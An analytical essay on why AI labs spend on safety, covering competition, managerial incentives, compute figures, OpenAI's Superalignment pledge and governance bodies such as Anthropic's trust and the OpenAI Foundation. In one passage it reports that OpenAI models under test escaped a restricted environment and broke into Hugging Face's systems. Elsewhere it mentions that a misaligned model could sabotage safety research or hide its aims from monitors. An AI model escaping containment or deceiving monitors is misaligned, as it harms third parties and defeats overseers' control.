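*Competition Laws, Norms and Corporate Social Responsibility* (2020), a study of about 1,800 companies in 47 countries, supports the same conclusion. It reports that companies' responsibility ratings rose when countries adopted stricter laws to promote competition, especially where people thought it important to treat others fairly. The ratings drew partly on companies' own annual reports and the news, so some of the rise may have been better publicity. The pattern may not hold everywhere, since stronger competition seems to have made companies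 in some Chinese industries behave worse in the early 2000s.

These results appear to contradict Shleifer, who thought competition drove out ethical conduct, but he had different customers in mind. He thought most people who buy shoes want them cheap and don't care who made them. Dewatripont and Tirole (2022) call consumers responsible if they buy less from a supplier that behaves immorally. When buyers are responsible and can see how a supplier behaves, competition gives the supplier a reason to behave better.

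Anthropic says that safety is good for business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune that it had found "synergies" between safety and making models that appeal to companies, because "businesses value trust and reliability." Anthropic's *Safety and Security info sheet*, written for business customers, presents its safety research as a way to keep AI reliable for them. A company would say this whether or not it was true, so the claims don't show how many sales safety brings in.

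A lab can also have its own reasons to want a safe model. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. A model with aims its developers did not intend could sabotage that work, and Anthropic would want to prevent this even if no customer asked.

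Customers have less reason to pay for safeguards that protect strangers than for ones that protect themselves. A bank wants a model that will not leak its data, but it gains almost nothing if the model refuses to help someone else design a pathogen, and it loses a little if the same safeguard blocks harmless questions from its own staff. A lab that only follows demand will do too little about such risks, and stronger competition may make it do even less.

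Anthropic lost the American government as a customer over a principle. Nolan reports that in February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models because it would not permit every lawful use, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also designated Anthropic a national security risk. Anthropic has challenged this in court with mixed results, and warned investors that other customers might delay or cancel purchases.

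Anthropic's refusal of a contract term is hard to explain if the company does only what sells, although the refusal may also have won it admirers among customers and recruits. It is weaker evidence about whether managers will do tedious duties, because refusing a term takes courage rather than months of dull testing, and leaders can be proud of it in public.

Mowshowitz read Anthropic's filing as playing down both the danger from AI and how much the company would give up to avoid it. He also concluded that Anthropic would slow development only together with the rest of the industry. A company about to sell shares has reason to sound less willing to sacrifice profit than it is, so the filing may understate what Anthropic's leaders would give up. But if Mowshowitz is right about slowing down, Anthropic treats the most expensive kind of delay as something it can't afford while its competitors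 keep going.

### Telling the explanations apart

A lab's leaders may fund research because they enjoy it, check models because they fear dismissal, and protect customers' data because customers pay for it. Each motive would lead them to respond differently when the lab's circumstances change.

| What changes | Safety as an amenity | Safety as a duty | Safety as a selling point |
|---|---|---|---|
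| The lab has more free money | More research that leaders like | Little change | Little change |
| Leaders become harder to dismiss | More research that leaders like | Less checking | Little change |
| Leaders own more of the company | Less research that does not pay | More checking, if accidents reduce profit | More of whatever pays |
| Customers can switch more easily | Less research, if profits fall | More checking, if accidents drive customers away | More safety that customers can see |
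| Customers lose interest in safety | Little change | Less checking, if customers used to punish accidents | Less safety of every visible kind |

The most revealing evidence would come from a change that made a lab's leaders harder to fire without making the lab richer. If safety is mainly an amenity, the lab should then do more of it. If leaders enjoy safety research but avoid duties such as testing and security, the lab should publish more papers while testing models for less time before launch and leaving security jobs unfilled. Anyone can count the papers, but outsiders seldom learn how long a lab tested a model or which launches it considered delaying. Even an accurate count of safety staff would not show whether anyone listened when those staff asked for more time.

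## What have AI labs spent on safety so far?

No AI lab publishes a safety budget based on a definition that other labs accept, so nobody knows how much the industry spends on safety. Safety spending is hard to define mainly because the same work can make a model both safer and easier to sell. Suppose a lab spends $10 million teaching a model not to make up medical facts. Fewer patients come to harm, and more hospitals buy the model. The lab could reasonably count all or none of the $10 million as safety spending.

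Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, faced the same difficulty in defining work that makes models more capable. They wanted a definition that could be used to limit such work and that companies could not evade by renaming their projects. Counting everything a lab does would have met those requirements, but they preferred to exempt some safety work so that labs could still spend computing power on it. In doubtful cases, they would count a project as capabilities work. A lab that wants to look responsible would count the same project as safety work, and could report a much larger safety budget as a result.

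Accounting rules require American companies to disclose their total spending on research and development, but not how much of it goes to safety.

### One week at Anthropic

The most concrete figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic considers this estimate conservative. It leaves out work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the computing used by classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous uses of a model. Safety research also tends to need less computing than training a frontier model, so safety's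 share of staff could be larger than 6%.

The two news reports differ on what a second figure, 12%, measures. IT之家 says it is safety's share of the research that AI carries out, while EconoTimes says it is the share of all research computing that goes to AI-driven work. If IT之家 is right, Anthropic relies on AI more for safety research than for its other research.

Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's view that computing is among the easiest inputs to AI research to verify. But one week is a small sample, and safety's share of computing can fall without any cut in safety research. If safety research uses 6 units and everything else uses 94, a new training run that needs another 50 will reduce the safety share from 6% to 4%.

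Even a small share may be a lot of money. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If half of that went to research and development, safety research would have used about $300 million, or less than 2% of the quarter's revenue. In the same quarter, Anthropic recorded $2 billion in charges for matching employees' charitable donations. So a shortage of money doesn't explain why safety research didn't get more, though a shortage of computing might.

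Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023. At the latest rate, it would spend close to $40 billion a year. As long as research and development gets more than about 18% of that, Anthropic now spends more on computing for safety research alone than it spent on all its computing in 2023. Spending on safety has therefore almost certainly grown a great deal, but we would need a comparable share for 2023 to know whether it has kept pace with the rest of the company.

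Anthropic also released figures on monitoring, which is closer to the tedious work that managers may avoid. Each week, its systems flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work for further checks and send the 50 or so most urgent to human reviewers. Outsiders can't judge whether 50 is enough, but if that number fell while the agents did more work, it might be a sign that managers were relaxing.

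### People, papers and grades

Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson counted people instead. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) concluded from a "rough estimate" that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, puts the total at about 373 of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. OpenAI had around 200 of them and xAI two or three.

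This share depends on how many people a lab employs for other purposes. If OpenAI has 4,000 employees and 200 work on safety, the share is 5%. Hiring 1,000 salespeople would reduce it to 4% without shrinking the safety team. The estimate also counts only people who work on safety full time, so it would omit 100 engineers who each spend a fifth of their week on safety, the equivalent of 20 full-time specialists.

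Headcounts will become a less useful measure of safety work as AI does more of the research, because a lab could do much more of it without hiring anyone. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 experiment in which nine AI agents ran a safety research project for a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers had closed 23% of it in a week.

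Safety publications are easier to count than safety staff. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covers 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, all published by the end of 2025. It uses a language model to classify each item as safety or non-safety based on its title. The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic, the lab best known for safety.

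The fall in Anthropic's safety share is weak evidence that the company was losing interest in safety. The count missed many safety articles on Anthropic's separate website for alignment research, which tries to make models pursue the aims their developers intend. The company had also begun to publish more about its products, which would lower the safety share even if its researchers wrote as many safety papers as before. OpenAI's rise is based on about six posts a year. DeepMind's total includes a lot of scientific work unrelated to frontier models, and all three labs keep much of their capabilities research secret. Even a perfect count of publications would mostly measure the safety work that researchers enjoy.

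The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, grades companies on a wider range of conduct in its AI Safety Index. In the winter 2025 edition, no company got an overall grade above C+, and none got above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from far more capable AI. The grades are based on what companies do and disclose, and a company can raise some of them without spending much, by publishing a policy. They are therefore a poor guide to spending, though they may reveal neglect that a large budget would hide.

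### Twenty per cent of what?

In July 2023, OpenAI made a public promise that seemed specific enough to check. It set up a research team called Superalignment, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and senior researcher Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than all humans combined. The company promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years."

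Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or almost nothing until the fourth year. The words "to date" mattered even more, because they tied the promise to the computing OpenAI had in 2023. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units that year and the amount tripled annually, the rate at which Epoch AI estimates its spending on computing grows. OpenAI would have 4,000 units in total over four years. The most generous reading would give safety 20 units a year, or 2% of that total, while 5 units a year would give it 0.5%. The promise was large only in the first year, when 20 units would have been a fifth of OpenAI's computing.

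Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it didn't get even that. They said the team received far less than 20% through the ordinary quarterly budget, and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips. The team published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but one of these people said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

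Most of the sources said the team's shortage of computing got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other directors voted to dismiss Sam Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. One source disagreed and said the team had been short of computing from the beginning.

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team of about 25 people. Leike wrote publicly that the team had at times been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." The other sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, but Leike's statement makes the anonymous sources' central claim hard to dismiss.

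OpenAI later told American senators that it was still keeping its promise, which Altman described as 20% of computing for safety work across the whole company. That description is hard to reconcile with the original announcement, which introduced the new team and pledged the computing to its effort in the same passage. Altman's description also made the promise nearly impossible to break, because OpenAI could decide which work counted as safety.

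If the sources are right about Sutskever's influence, the team's resources depended more on one executive who cared about the team's work than on the company's promise. This fits the view that safety research is a managerial amenity, which a lab may stop funding when the leader who values it loses power. But computing power was scarce, so even executives who cared about the research may have felt they couldn't spare much for it.

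### From a research team to monitoring

Goldman (2024) reported that OpenAI would fold the team's work into its wider research. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company would put more weight on testing the models it was developing than on theories about how to control future ones. Many of those who had worked on the longer-term problem left anyway. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) in August that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of highly capable AI had gone.

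In early 2026, OpenAI also disbanded its Mission Alignment team, according to a Platformer report cited in the newsletter Memorandum. The team's main job was to promote the company's mission, so its closure is weaker evidence about technical safety research.

OpenAI took on a large new safety cost in August 2026, when it began monitoring its riskiest work more closely. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring raises the computing cost of that work by about 20%, so work that used $100 million of computing before would now use about $120 million. OpenAI said it would not charge customers for the difference. The figure resembles the 2023 promise only by coincidence, since it is measured against the cost of the monitored work, not all of OpenAI's computing.

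OpenAI also paused some training of its newest models for two weeks while it attacked its research systems to find weaknesses and strengthened them. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it announced these changes. A month earlier, OpenAI models under test had escaped from a restricted environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. In early August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a new model, had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in the company's safety rules.

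Such delays are the clearest example so far of a lab carrying out a duty that takes effort. Fear of another incident is a more likely explanation than spare money, because OpenAI was spending cash much faster than planned and struggling to raise more. OpenAI may also have worried about losing customers, since few companies would want to buy from a lab whose models break into other people's computers.

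### Discipline or pressure at Google DeepMind?

A lab can also change what its safety researchers work on. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. They can try to explain a model completely, or look for tools that help with a particular safety problem. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved towards the second approach, which it can test on today's models.

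This may be good discipline. A complete explanation is an attractive and prestigious goal, so a team with plenty of slack might keep pursuing it long after the results became disappointing, much as Jensen's oil companies kept exploring.

But a company in a hurry for results may also give up research that takes ten years to succeed. That could be a serious loss, because monitors that miss part of what happens inside a model might fail to catch one that had learned to hide its aims.

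DeepMind's parent company is rich enough to wait, so a shortage of money probably didn't cause the change. The researchers may have found complete explanations harder than they had hoped. They may also expect much more powerful AI soon, in which case a method that takes ten years would arrive too late even if the parent company were willing to wait.

The team's budget history would help distinguish discipline from pressure. If DeepMind gave the team the same people and computing power for more practical work, discipline would be the more likely explanation. If the budget shrank, or if the team now worked mainly on problems that paying customers noticed, pressure would be more likely.

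### Which predictions can these figures test?

If safety research is an amenity, labs should do more of it when they have more money to spare. Anthropic's spending on safety seems to have grown with its wealth, but so did its spending on nearly everything else. A lab that funded safety only to please customers would also have spent more as its sales grew.

Anthropic could provide a better test by repeating its July measurement every year. The company raised about $81 billion in November, so figures for 2026 and 2027 would show whether safety research got a larger share of its computing once it had more money. But the founders also secured lasting control at about the same time, so the comparison would not separate the effect of the money from the effect of that control. Anthropic also expects its figures to change if labs agree to slow down together, as its chief executive has proposed.

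Comparing labs would require a common method. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company keep a database of everything it does with its chips and publish totals by type of use. In their example, capabilities research takes 66% of a lab's computing without a slowdown and 20% with one. They think strong audits could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. That would be accurate enough to detect such a large cut, but perhaps not a change in a safety share that is only about 6% of research computing.

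Even accurate figures would not show whether the spending prevents accidents. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that moves computing into safety research. When the computing is taken from customers and most of it arrives early, the chance of a catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. These results depend on the assumption that safety research produces knowledge that makes later AI models less dangerous.

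The published figures also can't show whether leaders who are hard to dismiss do less checking. Outsiders know about OpenAI's pause in August because the company announced it. If its leaders had decided to continue training, the company might not have announced anything.

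## How do mission, ownership form and outside scrutiny change what a lab does?

A lab's leaders can skip a test or waste a budget unless someone notices and has both a reason and a way to object. In a company, shareholders usually do this, because they lose money when managers waste it. But shareholders lose little when a lab risks other people's safety, and Anthropic's founders can outvote them. Labs have therefore added others who might object, including staff who believe in the mission, trustees, a charitable foundation and outside evaluators. Some of them can direct money, some can make managers do work they would rather avoid, and others can only reveal what managers did.

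### Staff who believe in the goal

Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak studied workers who care about their employer's goal in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005). Such workers need smaller bonuses because success is partly its own reward. In the earlier example, success in a project added 40 to profit. The owner's best bonus for a manager who cared only about money was 20, which led the manager to aim for a 20% chance of success. If success also gives the manager satisfaction, measured in the same units, then

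best bonus = (40 − satisfaction) ÷ 2

chance of success, in % = bonus + satisfaction.

A manager whose satisfaction is worth 20 needs a bonus of only 10 and aims for a 30% chance. The owner's average gain rises from 4 to 9.

Belief in the mission is valuable for safety work that nobody can measure, because it can produce effort that no contract could. A tester who dreads an accident will repeat a dull check without a bonus or a supervisor. But this works only with people who agree on what the mission requires. Besley and Ghatak warned that hiring people who share a mission can also entrench conservatism and resistance to innovation. For example, a researcher who joined a lab to explain how models work may resent being moved to product testing, and a manager who wants a quiet life may not insist on the move.

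A mission can also justify almost any expense. Anthropic has warned that AI could kill up to 8 billion people, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. A leader who thinks a new data centre would lower the chance of that by one in a million can credit it with saving 8,000 lives on average. At $10 million a life, the data centre would be worth $80 billion, roughly what Anthropic raised in its public offering. Nobody can measure a change that small, so no later event could prove the leader wrong.

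Anthropic's founders hold such a belief. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023) explains that they think the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. That may well be true, since a lab without advanced models can't easily study their dangers. But the belief also makes every expansion seem to serve the mission, so a leader could build an empire with a clear conscience. Colleagues who share the belief are unlikely to question it. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, described Silicon Valley as full of "echo chambers" where people really think their work is good for humanity.

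### What a public benefit corporation must do

OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Delaware law also requires the directors to consider the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity."

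Humanity has no legal way to enforce this. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and in a listed company they must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, about 24,000 shares would be enough, so many investment funds could sue. They would probably lose, because courts accept any decision by informed directors with no conflict of interest unless no sensible person would have approved it. The company must also report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but Delaware does not require it to use an outside standard.

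Public benefit corporation status mainly gives directors permission to consider the public as well as shareholders. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors had to accept Elon Musk's offer because the price was so high, even if they distrusted him. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, they could have considered the public too. The permission matters most when somebody wants to buy the company, since courts already give directors of ordinary companies wide freedom over everyday spending.

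The same permission can protect slack. Directors who turn down a generous bid may be defending the mission or their own jobs, and they would give a court the same explanation either way. There is little experience to go on, because few public benefit corporations have listed shares. Those that do, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic. The legal form lets directors spend money on safety, but it does not make them do so or make anyone check a model more carefully.

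### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic has gone further by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust elect and remove four of its seven directors. Most trusts manage property for particular people, but this one exists to keep Anthropic's pursuit of profit consistent with its mission. Morley and colleagues, who helped design the trust while acting as Anthropic's lawyers, say the founders wanted it because the laws and customs that restrain other powerful technologies did not yet restrain AI companies.

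Popular AI reports that, according to Anthropic's filing, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. A trustee who thought a release was reckless would have to persuade the directors to stop it, or help replace them. Trustees can ask the company for information, though under the 2023 arrangement it could refuse in order to protect customers' secrets or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. Before the company went public, it also had to give the trust advance warning of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

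Four of the trust's five seats are filled. Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. The others are Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. None of them made a career in AI safety, so they may be better at spotting a conflict of interest than a badly designed test. Their backgrounds fit Mowshowitz's view that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

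Zinner reports that trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose new trustees themselves after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. They have no financial stake in the company, so they have no financial reason to rush a release, but also none to stop managers from wasting money, much like the unpaid directors of nonprofit hospitals. However, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that Cuéllar was lenient with the company, but a trustee who hopes for a similar job has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers.

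The trust's majority has also been weaker in practice than on paper. A director left one of the trust's four seats in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three others, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that the charter then in force let the chief executive break ties. For about five months, the trust's directors could not outvote the others.

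### Who can overrule the trust?

Even with every seat filled, the trustees can't be sure of a majority. Ifeng (2026), in *Anthropic上市在即*, relays a TechCrunch report that, for one of their four seats, Anthropic's employees decide if the board's nominating committee rejects the trust's choice. The same applies if the trust tries to remove the director in that seat without alleging misconduct. If the committee and the employees both oppose the trust, it can count on only three of the seven seats. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the committee. Stock exchange rules allow this because the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company."

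Shareholders may be able to change the trust itself. Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a large enough majority could do so without the trustees' consent, and that the majority required would grow over time. An older charter, quoted in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, set one threshold at 85% of the votes. By October 2026, the charter no longer let shareholders override the trust. The trust agreement might, but Anthropic had not published it. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated *Wall Street Journal* article, called the trust opaque for that reason.

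Whether trustees should be easy to overrule is disputed. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, describes a paper in which Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter argue that people appointed to guard a company's mission can harm both investors and the mission. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it on social questions. In 2021, those directors decided not to renew the licence of the company's Israeli distributor. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost more than $20 billion in market value over the next few months, though other factors also affected its share price. In 2022, Unilever gave the distributor permanent rights to sell the ice cream, the opposite of what the directors had wanted.

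Fried thought Anthropic's trust was safer because investors could abolish it, which would make trustees back down before going too far. But he said this in June, before the founders received 50.1% of the general vote. If abolishing the trust depends on that vote, outside investors now need the founders' support to do it. And if the founders and employees can overrule the trust together, as Mowshowitz concluded, the trustees answer partly to the managers they are supposed to watch.

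Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, is more enthusiastic. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), he calls the arrangement one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance he has seen, though also a gamble on the trustees' character. He found nothing in Anthropic's filing that requires managers to consult the board before releasing a dangerous model. The trust can put pressure on managers through the directors it chooses, but it has no safety budget and doesn't have to report publicly on what its trustees see.

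### Five per cent for the public

According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic also put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of its stock, into a Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. Kahn reports that the fund will give to charities and may help people harmed by AI, such as workers who lose their jobs to it.

If the fund paid out 4% of that value a year, it would give away $2.8 billion. On the earlier rough estimate, Anthropic spends about $1.2 billion a year on computing for safety research. The fund could pay for a great deal of safety research outside the company, but its announced purposes don't require it to fund any. Its shares carry no votes on general matters, so it can't use them to object to anything Anthropic does. Its wealth also rises and falls with Anthropic's share price, so whoever runs it has a reason to welcome profitable releases.

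### A foundation that shares the profits

OpenAI's guardian has more power and a much larger financial interest. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its nonprofit parent became the OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% of the commercial company and can appoint and remove all its directors. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes to safety procedures and stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety standards. OpenAI accepted these terms in an agreement with California's attorney general, so a public official has a role in protecting them.

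The table compares what each body with power over directors would lose if a safety delay lowered the company's value by $1 billion. A body's loss would be the same if managers wasted $1 billion instead.

| Who chooses directors | Directors chosen | Share of profits | Loss from a $1 billion fall in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust | 4 of 7 | None | None |
| OpenAI Foundation | All | 26% | $260 million |
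| Alphabet's shareholders, for Google DeepMind | All | 100% | $1 billion |

The Foundation has good reason to object to waste, and may also hesitate over a delay, because it could give the money to charity instead. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." She still thought the agreement protected the public better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants.

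Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. To block a release, a director who had approved it for the company would have to reject it for the Foundation, which would be hard for anyone who dislikes conflict. The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and sits only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings but can't vote there.

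Fried doubts that the new structure restrains the Foundation's directors any more than the old one restrained the directors of 2023. When those directors dismissed Sam Altman, nearly all of OpenAI's 770 or so employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Fried thinks the dismissal made the company less safe, because the directors who cared most about safety lost their seats. But an independent review found that the directors dismissed Altman over a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, so the episode is weak evidence of how a safety veto would work. Employees might not threaten to resign over a two-month delay, so the committee's power to stop a release may be easier to use than the power to dismiss a chief executive.

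The committee would still have to decide to use its power. Under OpenAI's rules, an internal group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can force managers to do more only if it knows enough to challenge that decision.

The Foundation can also direct money. OpenAI announced in 2025 that the Foundation would begin by committing $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. Like Anthropic's fund, this money can support work outside the lab without making anyone inside more careful.

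### Google DeepMind's ordinary parent

Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, an ordinary company, so it has neither a trust nor a foundation. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that DeepMind's founders had spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure to gain more independence, partly because they didn't think a single company should control very powerful AI, and that Google had ended the talks.

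Alphabet's managers therefore decide how much DeepMind spends on safety and when it releases a model. They can see its work closely and have good reason to object to waste, but less reason to object to a risk that falls on outsiders. Google's founders put the motto "Don't be evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 stock market listing, but the motto was not legally binding. In 2025, Google dropped a published promise not to develop AI for weapons, and it did not need a trustee's permission to do so.

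That doesn't make DeepMind less careful than its rivals. Alphabet has the money to wait, and its other businesses would suffer if an accident damaged its reputation. But if DeepMind's managers did become careless, no outside board member would be responsible for saying so.

### Evaluators inside the lab

Trustees and directors mostly learn what managers choose to tell them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, the sort of access its own employees have. It compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can require METR to remove narrow pieces of information from a report, but it can't stop publication.

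METR's first results show the value and limits of this access. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. An outsider had corrected the company in public, which trustees had not done. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but without the evidence readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points.

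OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works on topics agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can fine the bank or restrict its business, and the bank can't dismiss the examiner, whereas METR can only publish. Its reports may still lead managers to do more checking if they expect customers, investors or officials to react. Coal mines owned by listed companies became safer after American law required those companies to report safety records, which suggests that publicity can work. But injuries are easy to understand, and readers may find it harder to judge whether a lab has tested a model properly.

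### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found a "breach of trust" because the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

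The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages and the rules. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while raising a real concern. A company also needs to protect some secrets even from people with good intentions.

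The dismissals could silence other employees even if OpenAI's account is accurate. If a researcher is due to receive $3 million in shares and sees a 5% chance that a frank conversation with an evaluator will get her dismissed, the conversation has an expected cost of $150,000. Her belief in the mission may outweigh that, but the generous pay that labs use to keep experienced staff also gives them more to lose by speaking up. OpenAI's agreement with METR, announced about a month after the dismissals, will be much more useful if it spells out what employees may say.

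### Auditors by the end of December

The American government has asked for more uniform scrutiny. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The name reflects an executive order of the same day, which told federal agencies to call all AI "super intelligence." According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may choose their auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors will check.

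Outside audits can fail when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Esther Duflo and three co-authors tested this in a two-year experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Auditors hired by the factories often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. The researchers assigned other auditors to factories at random, paid them from a common pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more honestly, and the factories they inspected cut their pollution.

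A regulator could penalize the factories, whereas the accord is voluntary. An audit may show that a lab skipped its own tests, but the accord gives the auditor no power to make the lab run them. The accord does at least cover Google and Meta, whose AI divisions have no trustees or foundation.

Companies may keep their promises anyway, because the government is a large customer and can punish a lab that displeases it. But earlier in 2026, it used that power against Anthropic for refusing to allow every lawful use of its models. A lab that fears the White House will try to do what the White House wants, which may or may not be the cautious choice.
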